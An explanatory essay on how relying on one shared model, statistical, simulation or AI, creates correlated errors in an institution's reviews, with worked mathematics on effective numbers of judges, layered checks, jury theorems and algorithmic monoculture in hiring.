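# Risks of a single shared world model in an institution's decision-making

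## How one model comes to serve a whole institution

Many institutions use one model to forecast, plan and set limits, whether it is a simulation, a statistical forecast or an AI system. Sharing a model has advantages and is often good management, but people who check one another's work with the same model tend to make the same mistakes. An error can then get past several reviewers who would each have caught it if they had worked independently. Insurers, bank supervisors, climate scientists and computer scientists have all studied parts of this problem, usually under different names.

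### One forecast, four approvals

In an invented company that makes heat pumps for houses, the planning department keeps a demand model based on ten years of sales, in which orders rise and fall with the number of new houses. An analyst enters this year's figures and gets a forecast of 100,000 units. A reviewer in another department corrects one mistyped figure, reruns the model, gets 98,000 and signs off. The risk office, which limits how many units' worth of parts the company may buy in advance, runs the model several thousand times with higher and lower house-building figures. It finds that sales stay above 85,000 in 95 percent of the runs and sets the limit at that number. The board receives one page with the forecast of 98,000, a note that a reviewer has checked it, and a plan to buy parts up to the limit, which it approves.

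Builders, meanwhile, have started connecting new estates to shared heating networks, so heat pump orders fall even though house-building holds up. The company sells 60,000 units and is left with parts for another 25,000.

No one was careless, and the review caught a typing error. But every calculation assumed the old link between new houses and heat pump orders. The risk office varied the number of houses thousands of times but never the link. On the question that mattered, the four approvals therefore amount to one piece of evidence for the plan. Calling a few builders would have been more useful than all the reruns.

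### The terms

"World model" is a term from AI research with roots in psychology. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik described thought as running a small internal model of reality to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines the term as an agent's internal model of the hidden state of its surroundings, how observations arise from that state, and how actions change it. A broader definition is more useful for institutions. In this sense, a world model is any representation of how some part of the world works, such as the heat pump company's demand model, that people use to predict what will happen or what an action would do.

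In *Business World Model*, Pang and Sayama (2026) apply the AI version of a world model to company planning. In their example, a subscription business wants to cut churn, the rate at which subscribers leave, by 2 percent, while targeting at most 20,000 people and losing no more than 0.01 percent of revenue. Language models interpret the request and explain the results, and a simulation engine does all the calculations. The system might offer two discount campaigns, each with an estimated 2.1 percent cut in churn, one with no loss of revenue and the other with a loss of 0.01 percent. A manager picks one. Both estimates come from the same engine, so if it overstates how many people a 10 percent discount will keep, both campaigns will fall short of their estimates, and the manager can't detect the error by comparing them.

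A shared model is one world model that several people, units or levels of an institution rely on for their judgments. The danger in sharing is correlated errors, which tend to occur on the same cases and in the same direction, so they do not cancel. Suppose four checkers each miss a certain kind of fault one time in five. All four will miss it about once in 625 cases if their misses are independent, but one time in five if they miss it for the same reason. Most real groups fall between these extremes, and a short formula relates the strength of the correlation to how much an extra judge helps.

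Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one pest can destroy a crop of a single species. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use it more narrowly, for a domain in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions, and call the alternative polyculture. They also warn against drawing conclusions from the farming analogy alone.

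Bank supervisors use "model risk" to mean, broadly, the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators, advises banks to assess this risk both for each model and across all their models together, because common assumptions, data or methods can cause problems in several models at once. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

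### Three situations that the evidence often mixes

Research on monoculture covers one model used within a single institution, one model used by many institutions, and different models that make similar errors. The harm and the remedy differ from case to case.

Within one institution, a shared world model mainly weakens people's ability to check one another's work, as at the heat pump company. AI tools make it easy for an institution to end up with such a model. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that Uber would extend one AI agent platform from a pilot of 1,000 people to more than 30,000 employees. Employees who only use such a tool to format slides aren't relying on its judgment about the world. But an analyst, a reviewer and a risk officer who each ask it whether a market will grow are sharing a world model, whether or not anyone planned it. By contrast, Kell (2026), in *Hitachi's CIO says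 the Japanese conglomerate's enterprise AI strategy isn't one-size-fits-all*, reports that Hitachi has no single AI tool for its 290,000 staff.

When many institutions use one model, the harm reaches outsiders or a whole market. A job applicant rejected by one firm's software meets the same software at the next firm. Insurers that license the same storm model run short of money after the same storm. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) states the strongest form of this worry, that errors become perfectly correlated across institutions that use the same model, and credits it to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). "Perfectly" is too strong for most real cases, since it requires every institution to feed the model the same inputs and always follow its output.

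Different models can make the same errors because they were built from shared components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Bommasani and colleagues (2022), who measured the extent to which different systems with shared pre-trained components reject the same people. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research group, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and the correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. A manager overseeing a group of AI reviewers could mistake such a shared error for corroboration.

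A result about one of these situations may be irrelevant to another. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. That may well be right about hiring, but it has no bearing on whether a reviewer can catch an analyst's error. Buying a second model helps an institution only to the extent that the two models fail on different cases.

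### Where an error enters and who inherits it

The fullest account of how models work inside organizations is *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* (2015), by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, whose members included academics, insurers, brokers and model vendors. It starts from the idea that the mathematics and software are only part of a modelling process, and that how people use them can matter far more. The table lists six parts of that process, with examples from catastrophe insurance, which covers events such as storms and floods. The last column follows from the order of the parts.

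| Part | Example | An error that can enter | Who inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Street address, sums insured | The insurer knows only the county, though flood risk depends on the exact site | Anyone who prices that contract or adds it to a total |
| Parameters | How often storms strike, how much damage they do | Modellers fill gaps in past claims with averages, which misjudges some types of building | Every user, on every contract of that type |
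| Methodology | Simulation of many possible years | The design leaves out a whole kind of loss | Every user, including those who run stress tests with the model |
| Controls | Peer review, audit, tests against past data | Reviewers look hard only at surprising results | Everyone who takes the word "validated" on trust |
| Metrics | The loss expected to be exceeded in only one year in 200 | A single figure drops the model's known limits | The board, regulators, rating agencies |
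| Recipients | Underwriters, brokers, actuaries, regulators | An executive bases strategy on a figure meant for daily monitoring | Whoever carries out the decision |

The reviewer at the heat pump company could see the mistyped figure, an input error, by comparing the entry with its source. The fixed link between houses and orders was part of the model's method, so rerunning the model reproduced it. Checks that people make with a model often catch errors in its inputs but rarely catch errors in the model itself.

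The working party's example of a methodological gap is the Thai floods of 2011, which hit many industrial estates at once in a country with a quarter of the world's hard drive market. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, put its liability from the floods at £1.4 billion. Catastrophe models covered the damaged buildings but not contingent business interruption, the losses of firms elsewhere whose suppliers had stopped work. A second underwriter using the same model would have missed those losses too.

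### Model, organization and behaviour

The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party sorts the causes of shared error into models, organizations and human behaviour.

Models cause problems even for perfectly rational users. Models fitted to the same historical data will have correlated errors, and for very rare events the chance that the model is wrong can exceed the chance of the event. The working party cites an estimate of about one nuclear meltdown per million reactor-years. Three major accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years of civil operation suggest a rate of about two per 10,000, roughly 200 times as high. The comparison is slightly unfair because the estimate comes from a survey of advanced designs and the accidents happened at older plants, but it still shows that a small, precise estimate offers little reassurance. A model can also change what it measures. Before the 2008 financial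 crisis, bond rating models contributed to a bubble, which made the underlying risk worse.

Organizations decide which models people may use and who hears about a model's limits. Much of the pressure to use a single model comes from the market, where large costs favour a few vendors. An insurer that licenses a model also has less reason to keep people who could criticize it, which the working party calls an "outsourcing of cognition". Vendors build models where customers already do business, so rare risks get less attention. Supervisors may add to the pressure by looking hardest at models whose results differ from what they expect.

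People can make correlated errors even when the model they share is accurate. They anchor on a number they have already seen. An employee who notices a problem may keep quiet because colleagues could speak up instead, and because their silence suggests that there is no problem. People also look harder for errors when a result is unexpected. The working party quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on measurements of the electron's charge after Robert Millikan's slightly low result. Later values rose only gradually, because physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake, while those who got one close to his looked less hard. People who check an institution's official forecast can likewise be less critical of results that agree with it. Over-reliance on automation, which the working party calls the autopilot problem, adds to these effects.

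The account rests on expert judgment, simulations and a pilot study of underwriters, and its contributors come disproportionately from London catastrophe modelling. Sandberg (2015), a member of the group, calls the problem generic in *All models are wrong, some are useful* and extends it to climate models and military war games. That seems right about the mechanisms, since none of them depends on insurance, but their strength in other fields has to be measured.

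### Why institutions choose one model anyway

The most obvious reason to share a model is cost, since few insurers could pay on their own for the data and specialists a serious hurricane model needs. Using one modelling framework also makes an insurer's estimates consistent, so it can compare life policies with hurricane cover on a common scale. The working party credits quantitative models with lowering insurers' cost of capital and making insurance more affordable.

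Large organizations also need their plans to fit together. In the US government, the Council of Economic Advisers, the Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) produce one economic forecast for the president's budget, and OMB (2018) requires all agencies' budget materials to be consistent with its assumptions. Otherwise one department could plan for high unemployment and another for low, and the combined budget would rest on contradictory assumptions. But the shared forecast goes out of date. According to the White House's *Update on the Administration's Economic Assumptions* (2024), officials settled the assumptions for the 2025 budget in early November 2023, four months before the update appeared.

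Companies have had the same argument about demand forecasts. SupplyChainBrain's *There Is No Magic Number for Demand Forecasting* (2013), a trade article, accepts that departments need a common plan but objects to imposing one unchanging forecast on sales, finance, procurement and manufacturing. IBF's *The Myth of Consensus*, written for professional forecasters, argues that a one-number forecast leads people to agree to figures they cannot meet. It proposes instead that each department state the risks it sees to the number, which takes more work.

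A single model also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. Hedden and Raghavan note that bias may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm than when they emerge from many. Likewise, when an institution relies on one model, an auditor knows which model to examine.

Regulation sometimes also encourages an institution to use one model widely. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, a firm may calculate its required capital with its own internal model if the supervisor approves. The relevant article, which the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, publishes as *Use test*, requires the firm to show that the model is widely used and important in its governance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) specifies that the model must support business strategy, the board must regularly discuss its results, and the firm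 must take its outputs into account when developing risk limits and include them in internal reports. The PRA's *Use Test* applies the same principle to British insurers.

This legal requirement resembles the heat pump company's arrangement, and there is a sensible case for it. An insurer that has to run its business on a model cannot easily keep a more favourable one just for the supervisor. The rules also require directors to understand the model's limitations and firms to change a model that fails validation. They do not forbid a second model, but the working party is concerned that the use test will probably lead firms to rely less on alternatives, since they already have to use the approved model throughout the business.

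Managers also have a personal reason to follow the official model, which the working party illustrates with the old office saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. If they follow the model and it is wrong, they share the blame with others, but if they overrule it after the firm has spent vast sums on it, they will probably bear the blame for any mistake alone.

### What each kind of evidence can show

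If we know how strongly a group's errors are correlated, we can calculate how much the group loses as a result. Mathematics alone cannot establish how strong that correlation is in any real institution. Simulations can show which conditions favour one model or several, but their results depend on the conditions their builders chose.

Tests of AI models on questions with known answers measure how often different models get the same questions wrong, though test questions differ from board decisions. Experiments on people can isolate the effect of a shared model on judgment, but the tasks are usually short, with little at stake. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have compared sets of models with one another and, where outcomes are known, with those outcomes. These comparisons are mainly evidence about different models that make similar errors.

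Hiring records contain real decisions, but they mostly concern many employers that share a vendor. Surveys can show how widely people use a model, but not how often it misled them. Case reports come closest to the heat pump company's situation, because investigators can trace one error from one person's work to the next. But investigators write these reports after failures, so they rarely cover institutions whose shared model served them well.

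## The mathematics of shared error

Reviewers in an institution may estimate a number, such as next year's sales, or vote to approve or reject a proposal. The institution can average the estimates, but it needs a rule for combining the votes. Correlated errors make both the average and the combined vote less reliable, and simple algebra is usually enough to calculate by how much.

### Averaging estimates

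Suppose n judges each estimate the same number. A judge's error is the estimate minus the true value. Assume that every judge's errors average zero over many cases and have the same variance, σ², which is the average squared error. Its square root, σ, is the spread, roughly the size of a typical error. Assume also that the observed errors of any two judges have correlation ρ.

To find the variance of the average, start with the sum of the errors. Its variance includes each judge's own variance, which makes nσ². It also includes a term ρσ² for every ordered pair of different judges, and there are n(n−1) of those. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

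variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

As the group grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks but the first, ρ, stays the same, so adding judges cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

The effective number of judges follows directly. The average of m judges with uncorrelated errors has variance σ²/m. Setting that equal to the variance above gives

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

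*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The table applies it to ten judges, each with a spread of 10.

| Correlation of observed errors (ρ) | Effective number of judges | Spread of the average | Effective number with unlimited judges (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 1.3 |

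At a modest correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred judges to only 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind for errors that follow a joint normal distribution and called them "remarkably low". Halving the correlation to 0.15 makes ten judges equivalent to 4.3 independent ones.

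By the same arithmetic, adding a second model can help more than adding analysts. Suppose ten analysts use one forecasting model and their errors have correlation 0.77. Hiring ten more analysts who use the same model leaves the effective number at about 1.3. If instead five of the original ten switch to an equally good model whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, the effective number rises to about 2.5. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real models tend to share some errors.

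Shared errors are also hard to detect. People often gauge a group's reliability by how much its members disagree, but an error that everyone shares moves all the estimates together and produces no disagreement. Ten judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.77 will typically differ from their own average by only about 4.8. Someone who assumed independence would divide that by √10 and conclude that the average is off by about 1.5. It is typically off by 8.9, nearly six times as much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a milder case among ten AI judges, where a mean error correlation of 0.206 meant that a test assuming independence understated the variance by a factor of about 2.85.

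A group with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel did better than any single member. An average of equally good judges is never worse than one of them. The formula shows how much confidence a group's agreement deserves.

### Checks in layers

Three checks that each miss 20 percent of bad proposals together miss only 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, if their misses are independent.

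Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one common cause, such as a forecasting model that all three checkers consult. That cause lets 10 percent of bad proposals through every check at once. The other half of the misses are each checker's own, and all three coincide with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. Together the checks miss

0.1 + 0.1³ = 0.101

or about 10 percent of bad proposals, roughly thirteen times the figure for independent checks.

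Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. They use it for safety systems with duplicated parts, because a single event such as a flood or software fault can disable all the duplicates at once. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto model for such failures, since the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

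The common cause accounts for most of the bad proposals that all three checks miss, even when it is fairly rare. If it causes a tenth of each check's misses, the three checks together miss about 2.6 percent of bad proposals, more than three times the rate for independent checks. With beta at one half, adding a fourth check of the same kind lowers the total only from 10.1 to 10.01 percent, while eliminating half of the misses from the common cause would lower it to about 5.1 percent. So an institution that finds a fault in its shared model usually gains more from repairing it than from adding another layer of approval.

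### How many approvals a proposal needs

A review process can make two kinds of mistake: accepting bad proposals and rejecting good ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organization's structure affects the balance between them. In a hierarchy, a proposal needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough, as when an inventor can keep approaching investors until one says yes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees and worked out the best committee size and level of consensus.

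To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each of the three checks from the last example wrongly rejects 20 percent of good proposals and wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad ones. The table compares independent mistakes with mistakes that have a common cause. In the common-cause columns, all three checks err together in 10 percent of cases, and in the remaining cases each errs independently one time in nine, so each check's overall error rate stays at 20 percent.

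| Rule | Bad accepted, independent errors | Good rejected, independent errors | Bad accepted, common cause | Good rejected, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve (hierarchy) | 0.8% | 48.8% | 10.1% | 36.8% |
| Two of three must approve (majority) | 10.4% | 10.4% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| One approval suffices (polyarchy) | 48.8% | 0.8% | 36.8% | 10.1% |

When errors are independent, a hierarchy rejects almost half of the good proposals but blocks nearly all of the bad ones. The common cause removes most of that protection. It also makes the hierarchy reject fewer good proposals, because three checkers who think alike raise fewer separate objections, so the process runs more smoothly.

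Whether a strict rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common. With independent errors, moving from two required approvals to three rejects another 38.4 percent of good proposals and stops another 9.6 percent of bad ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a bad proposal does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. With the common cause, the same change rejects another 23.7 percent of good proposals and stops only about another 3 percent of bad ones. The harm ratio must then exceed eight, so shared errors can make a unanimity rule counterproductive where independent errors would have justified it.

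Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend Sah and Stiglitz's analysis to correlated votes and prove that much of this pattern is general. In their model, more correlation always makes a hierarchy accept more bad proposals and a polyarchy accept fewer good ones. As the correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size performs like a single member, whichever rule it uses. They also show that requiring everyone's approval fails as a group grows, because someone will eventually object to any proposal, good or bad. A large committee should therefore choose what fraction of its members must approve, and set it higher the more harm accepting bad proposals would do.

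### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for large committees is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and that the votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The majority's error rate then falls toward zero as the group grows. If each voter is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three errs in 10.4 percent of cases, a majority of five in 5.8 percent and a majority of nine in 2 percent.

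The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both of Condorcet's conclusions controversial, that larger groups are more likely to be right and that huge groups are nearly infallible. Much of the dispute concerns the assumption that votes are independent. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) points out that the theorem as stated is not true without this assumption.

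Jurors who never speak to one another can still fail to be independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, observe that jurors see a shared body of evidence rather than the crime itself, so the evidence is the latest common cause of all their votes. Adding jurors makes the majority a better guide to what the evidence suggests, but if the evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Reviewers who read the output of one shared model are in much the same position.

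Another standard approach adds an "opinion leader", someone outside the group who influences the voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the leader's influence into ordinary covariance and correlation, so that results about one description of dependence apply to the other. A shared model can act as the opinion leader. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time. Each committee member adopts its answer half the time, and otherwise makes an independent judgment that is also right 80 percent of the time. Two members' errors are linked only when both adopt the model's answer, which happens in a quarter of cases, so the correlation between their observed errors is 0.25.

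When the shared model is wrong, a member reaches the right answer only by ignoring it (probability 0.5) and then judging correctly (probability 0.8), which gives a probability of 0.4. Most members of a large committee will therefore be wrong whenever the model is. As the committee grows, its error rate approaches 20 percent, the same as the model's alone, even though each member ignores the model half the time.

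If the members follow the model only a third of the time, each has a 53 percent chance of being right when the model is wrong, so the majority in a large enough committee will correct it nearly every time. If they follow it more than three eighths of the time, that chance falls below half, and a large enough committee will nearly always repeat the model's errors. Small differences in how much people rely on a model can therefore reverse the result in a large committee, though the change is more gradual in a small one.

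*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews work by Ladha (1992), who showed that a majority can outperform an individual voter under broad conditions even when votes are correlated, although its advantage shrinks as correlation rises. Negative correlation between groups can even improve a majority's accuracy, because one group tends to be right where the other is wrong. The review also cites Kaniovski (2010), who found that groups with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Accuracy therefore depends on the full pattern of who errs together, which a single number cannot capture.

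### The error floor of a large committee

Li and Hai calculate what remains of the jury theorem when shared error varies smoothly from case to case. They give each judge a hidden score on each case:

Z = √ρ · W + √(1−ρ) · ε

W is the same for every judge and can represent how misleading the case is. The other term, ε, is independent for each judge. Both follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge decides correctly when their score falls below a cutoff, Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the judge's accuracy. Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a judge who is right 80 percent of the time, the cutoff is 0.84. The correlation between judges' hidden scores is ρ, which is higher than the correlation between their observed errors.

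Now let the committee grow without limit. On any one case W is fixed, and the judges' own terms cancel out in a large enough group. More than half the judges will be right exactly when √ρ · W is below the cutoff, which means when W is below Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The majority errs on all the other cases, so its error rate is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, dividing 0.84 by √0.6 (about 0.775) gives about 1.09. About 14 percent of the bell curve lies beyond that point, so even a committee of unlimited size errs about 14 percent of the time, against 20 percent for one member. A ρ of 0.6 is realistic for at least one kind of committee, since it is close to the average that Li and Hai measured between openly available AI models from different families.

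The table gives this error floor for other correlations, with every judge right 80 percent of the time.

| Correlation of hidden scores (ρ) | Correlation of observed errors | Error rate of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 17% |

Li and Hai prove that if errors are positively correlated on both good and bad proposals, every rule that uses only the votes leaves some error, however it counts them. Reducing error below this floor requires information that the votes do not contain, such as a new source of data or a judge whose errors have a different cause.

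The size of the floor depends on Li and Hai's assumptions that all judges are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and the common factor follows a bell curve. The committee that adopted a model's answer half the time had an observed error correlation of 0.25 and a floor of 20 percent. Under those assumptions, the same observed correlation gives a floor of about 10 percent. The formula is a good reference point, but an institution that knows only how often pairs of its reviewers err together could easily misestimate its floor by a factor of two.

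### Why unanimous approval can be weak evidence

People usually find a unanimous committee more convincing than a divided one, and they are right to if the members' errors are independent. If half of all proposals are good and each of the three checks errs 20 percent of the time, one approval raises the probability that a proposal is good to 80 percent, and three independent approvals raise it to more than 98 percent.

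With the common cause from the earlier table, three approvals raise the probability that the proposal is good only to about 86 percent. Two approvals and one rejection raise it to about 89 percent, so the divided vote is slightly better evidence than the unanimous one. The common cause makes all three checks err together, so a split vote proves that it was absent, and without it each check errs only one time in nine. After a unanimous vote, it may still have been present. Ten approvals out of ten would raise the probability only to about 73 percent, less than a single approval would, because ten checkers working properly would usually produce at least one mistaken objection to a good proposal.

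In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect for police line-ups. They use a figure from earlier experiments, in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time. For an innocent suspect they use about 13 percent, which assumes that mistaken witnesses choose at random among six people. They then suppose that 1 percent of line-ups are badly biased, for example because the suspect stands out, so that each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt is about 94 percent after three witnesses have all picked the suspect, but only about 59 percent after ten. No number of unanimous witnesses can bring it to 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three.

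Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law. A defendant went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin, which had 23 members for ordinary capital cases, voted to condemn him. In the line-up model, the probability of guilt with 23 unanimous witnesses is barely above one half.

Unanimity is not always suspicious. In Li and Hai's model, if errors are equally correlated on good and bad proposals, each additional approval makes it more likely that a proposal is good. The paradox can appear when errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals. In their nine-member example, eight approvals are stronger evidence than nine. The paradox also appears when the shared error is an occasional complete failure, as with the biased line-ups or the heat pump company's demand model.

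The rejection in the split vote was informative because a checker had examined the proposal and disagreed. Dissent is not valuable in itself. A reviewer ordered to object to everything would object whether or not the shared model had failed, so their objections would be no evidence of a failure.

### When one shared model does better

This section has so far assumed that all judges are equally good, but institutions often adopt a shared model because it is better than the judgments it replaces. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and their competence are in "fundamental tension". Common training, data and methods tend to make people more accurate but also give them the same blind spots. Which effect is larger depends on how much accuracy improves and how correlated the errors become.

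Suppose five judges and a model are all right on average, but each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the model's have a standard deviation of 6. If the judges' errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5, so the average is more accurate than the model. If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average is 100 × (0.3 + 0.7/5) = 44. Its standard deviation is then about 6.6, so the model is more accurate. The average and the model are equally accurate when the correlation is 0.2.

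Adding judges can sometimes reverse the result. At a correlation of 0.3, a group of twelve narrowly beats the model. But if the correlation exceeds 0.36, the variance of the judges' average stays above the model's 36 however many judges are added. People in one profession who learned from the same textbooks and read the same news could well be that strongly correlated before anyone gives them a model. If so, replacing their judgments with a better shared model would lose little independence.

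The comparison can also depend on bias, a constant tendency to err in one direction. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, and its square adds to the average squared error. If the model with a spread of 6 also ran 5 units too high on average, its typical error would be √(36 + 25), or about 7.8, and even the correlated judges would be more accurate. A shared bias of 5 among the independent judges would raise their error from 4.5 to about 6.7, which is more than the unbiased model's 6. An institution can measure these quantities only if it has many past cases with known outcomes. For a rare decision, such as whether to enter a new market, it will mostly have to guess.

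Unequal skill matters as well, because a plain average gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. If two unbiased judges have error spreads of 6 and 10, their plain average beats the better judge alone only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.07. With the best possible weights, giving the weaker judge a positive weight helps as long as the correlation is below 0.6. Kohli found something similar in a panel of nine AI judges, which was equivalent to only about two independent judges and did no better than its best member. In one set of tests, even the panel's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

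An institution can combine the model's forecast with the judges'. The average of the five judges with correlation 0.3 has variance 44, and the model's forecast has variance 36. If the judges' errors are unrelated to the model's, a plain average of the two forecasts has variance (44 + 36)/4 = 20, or a spread of 4.5. That is as good as five fully independent judges and better than either forecast alone. If the judges read the model's forecast before making their own, their errors will probably move towards the model's. In this example, if the judges' own accuracy is unchanged, the plain average is no better than the model alone once the correlation between the two forecasts' errors reaches about 0.8.

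## Formal arguments and simulations on using one model or many

People who share a model sometimes choose from the same set of options, rather than all judging one proposal. Research teams may pick projects from one list, and firms may hire from one pool of applicants, so each choice changes what is left for whoever chooses next. Theorists have studied this situation mostly through hiring. Other researchers have simulated organizations that learn over many years and insurers that face many disasters.

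### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, mistakes included, while the evaluators make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

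Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but the two firms together hire worse people than if both had used their own evaluators. This harm occurs under ordinary conditions, whereas the usual comparison with crop disease suggests that monoculture is dangerous only when something unusual happens.

Three invented candidates are enough to show this. A is outstanding, and B is slightly better than C, but neither B nor C is worth much, so the result depends mainly on whether anyone hires A. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor of φ, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranker. In the table, φ is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm.

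| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, evaluator | Probability, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so they miss A only when it ranks A last, which happens 12.4 percent of the time. If both use their own evaluators, they miss A when the first firm hires B and the second ranks C above A (6.8 percent), or when the first hires C and the second ranks B above A (4.8 percent). The total is 11.6 percent, so the two weaker evaluators miss A slightly less often than the algorithm does.

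Each firm still has good reason to use the algorithm, as its own chances of hiring A show.

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 43.8 percent chance of hiring A, down from 44.2 percent if both had used their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver. The chance that someone hires A is highest, at 89.4 percent, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its evaluator.

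The loss is small in this example and appears only in a narrow range. An evaluator ranks A first 57.1 percent of the time. Both firms will choose the algorithm once it ranks A first about 59.2 percent of the time, but sharing it is better than using two evaluators only from about 61.7 percent. The mixed arrangement remains the best until the algorithm reaches about 69 percent.

### Why it happens, and how bad it can get

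Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A firm that hires second then gains from using an independent ranking, because it may find a top choice that its rival overlooked. The second condition is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better people behind.

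Suppose the algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the evaluators and slowly improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because it gives a fresh ranking. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so sharing the algorithm with its rival is worth exactly as much as using its own evaluator against that rival. But its evaluator is worth more to it when the rival uses an evaluator too, so both firms would be better off with evaluators than with the shared algorithm. A tiny further improvement in the algorithm makes both firms adopt it, but is too small to make up that difference.

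These conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates when the errors in their scores follow a bell curve or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case, with Laplace errors and 15 candidates, in which the conditions fail and the second firm does better with the same ranking as its rival. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. They also caution that the Mallows model does not account for how far apart the candidates are. In the example above, the evaluators confuse an outstanding candidate with an ordinary one as easily as they confuse two near-equals, which exaggerates the harm.

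The losses in the paper's own examples are modest. With three candidates of randomly drawn quality and bell-curve errors, sharing one model can reduce the total value by about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, sharing lowers each firm's average result from 0.552 to 0.551.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice freely, their hires are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. (The Kleinberg of the 2021 paper is Jon.) They assume that no hire has negative value and that every source is more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly.

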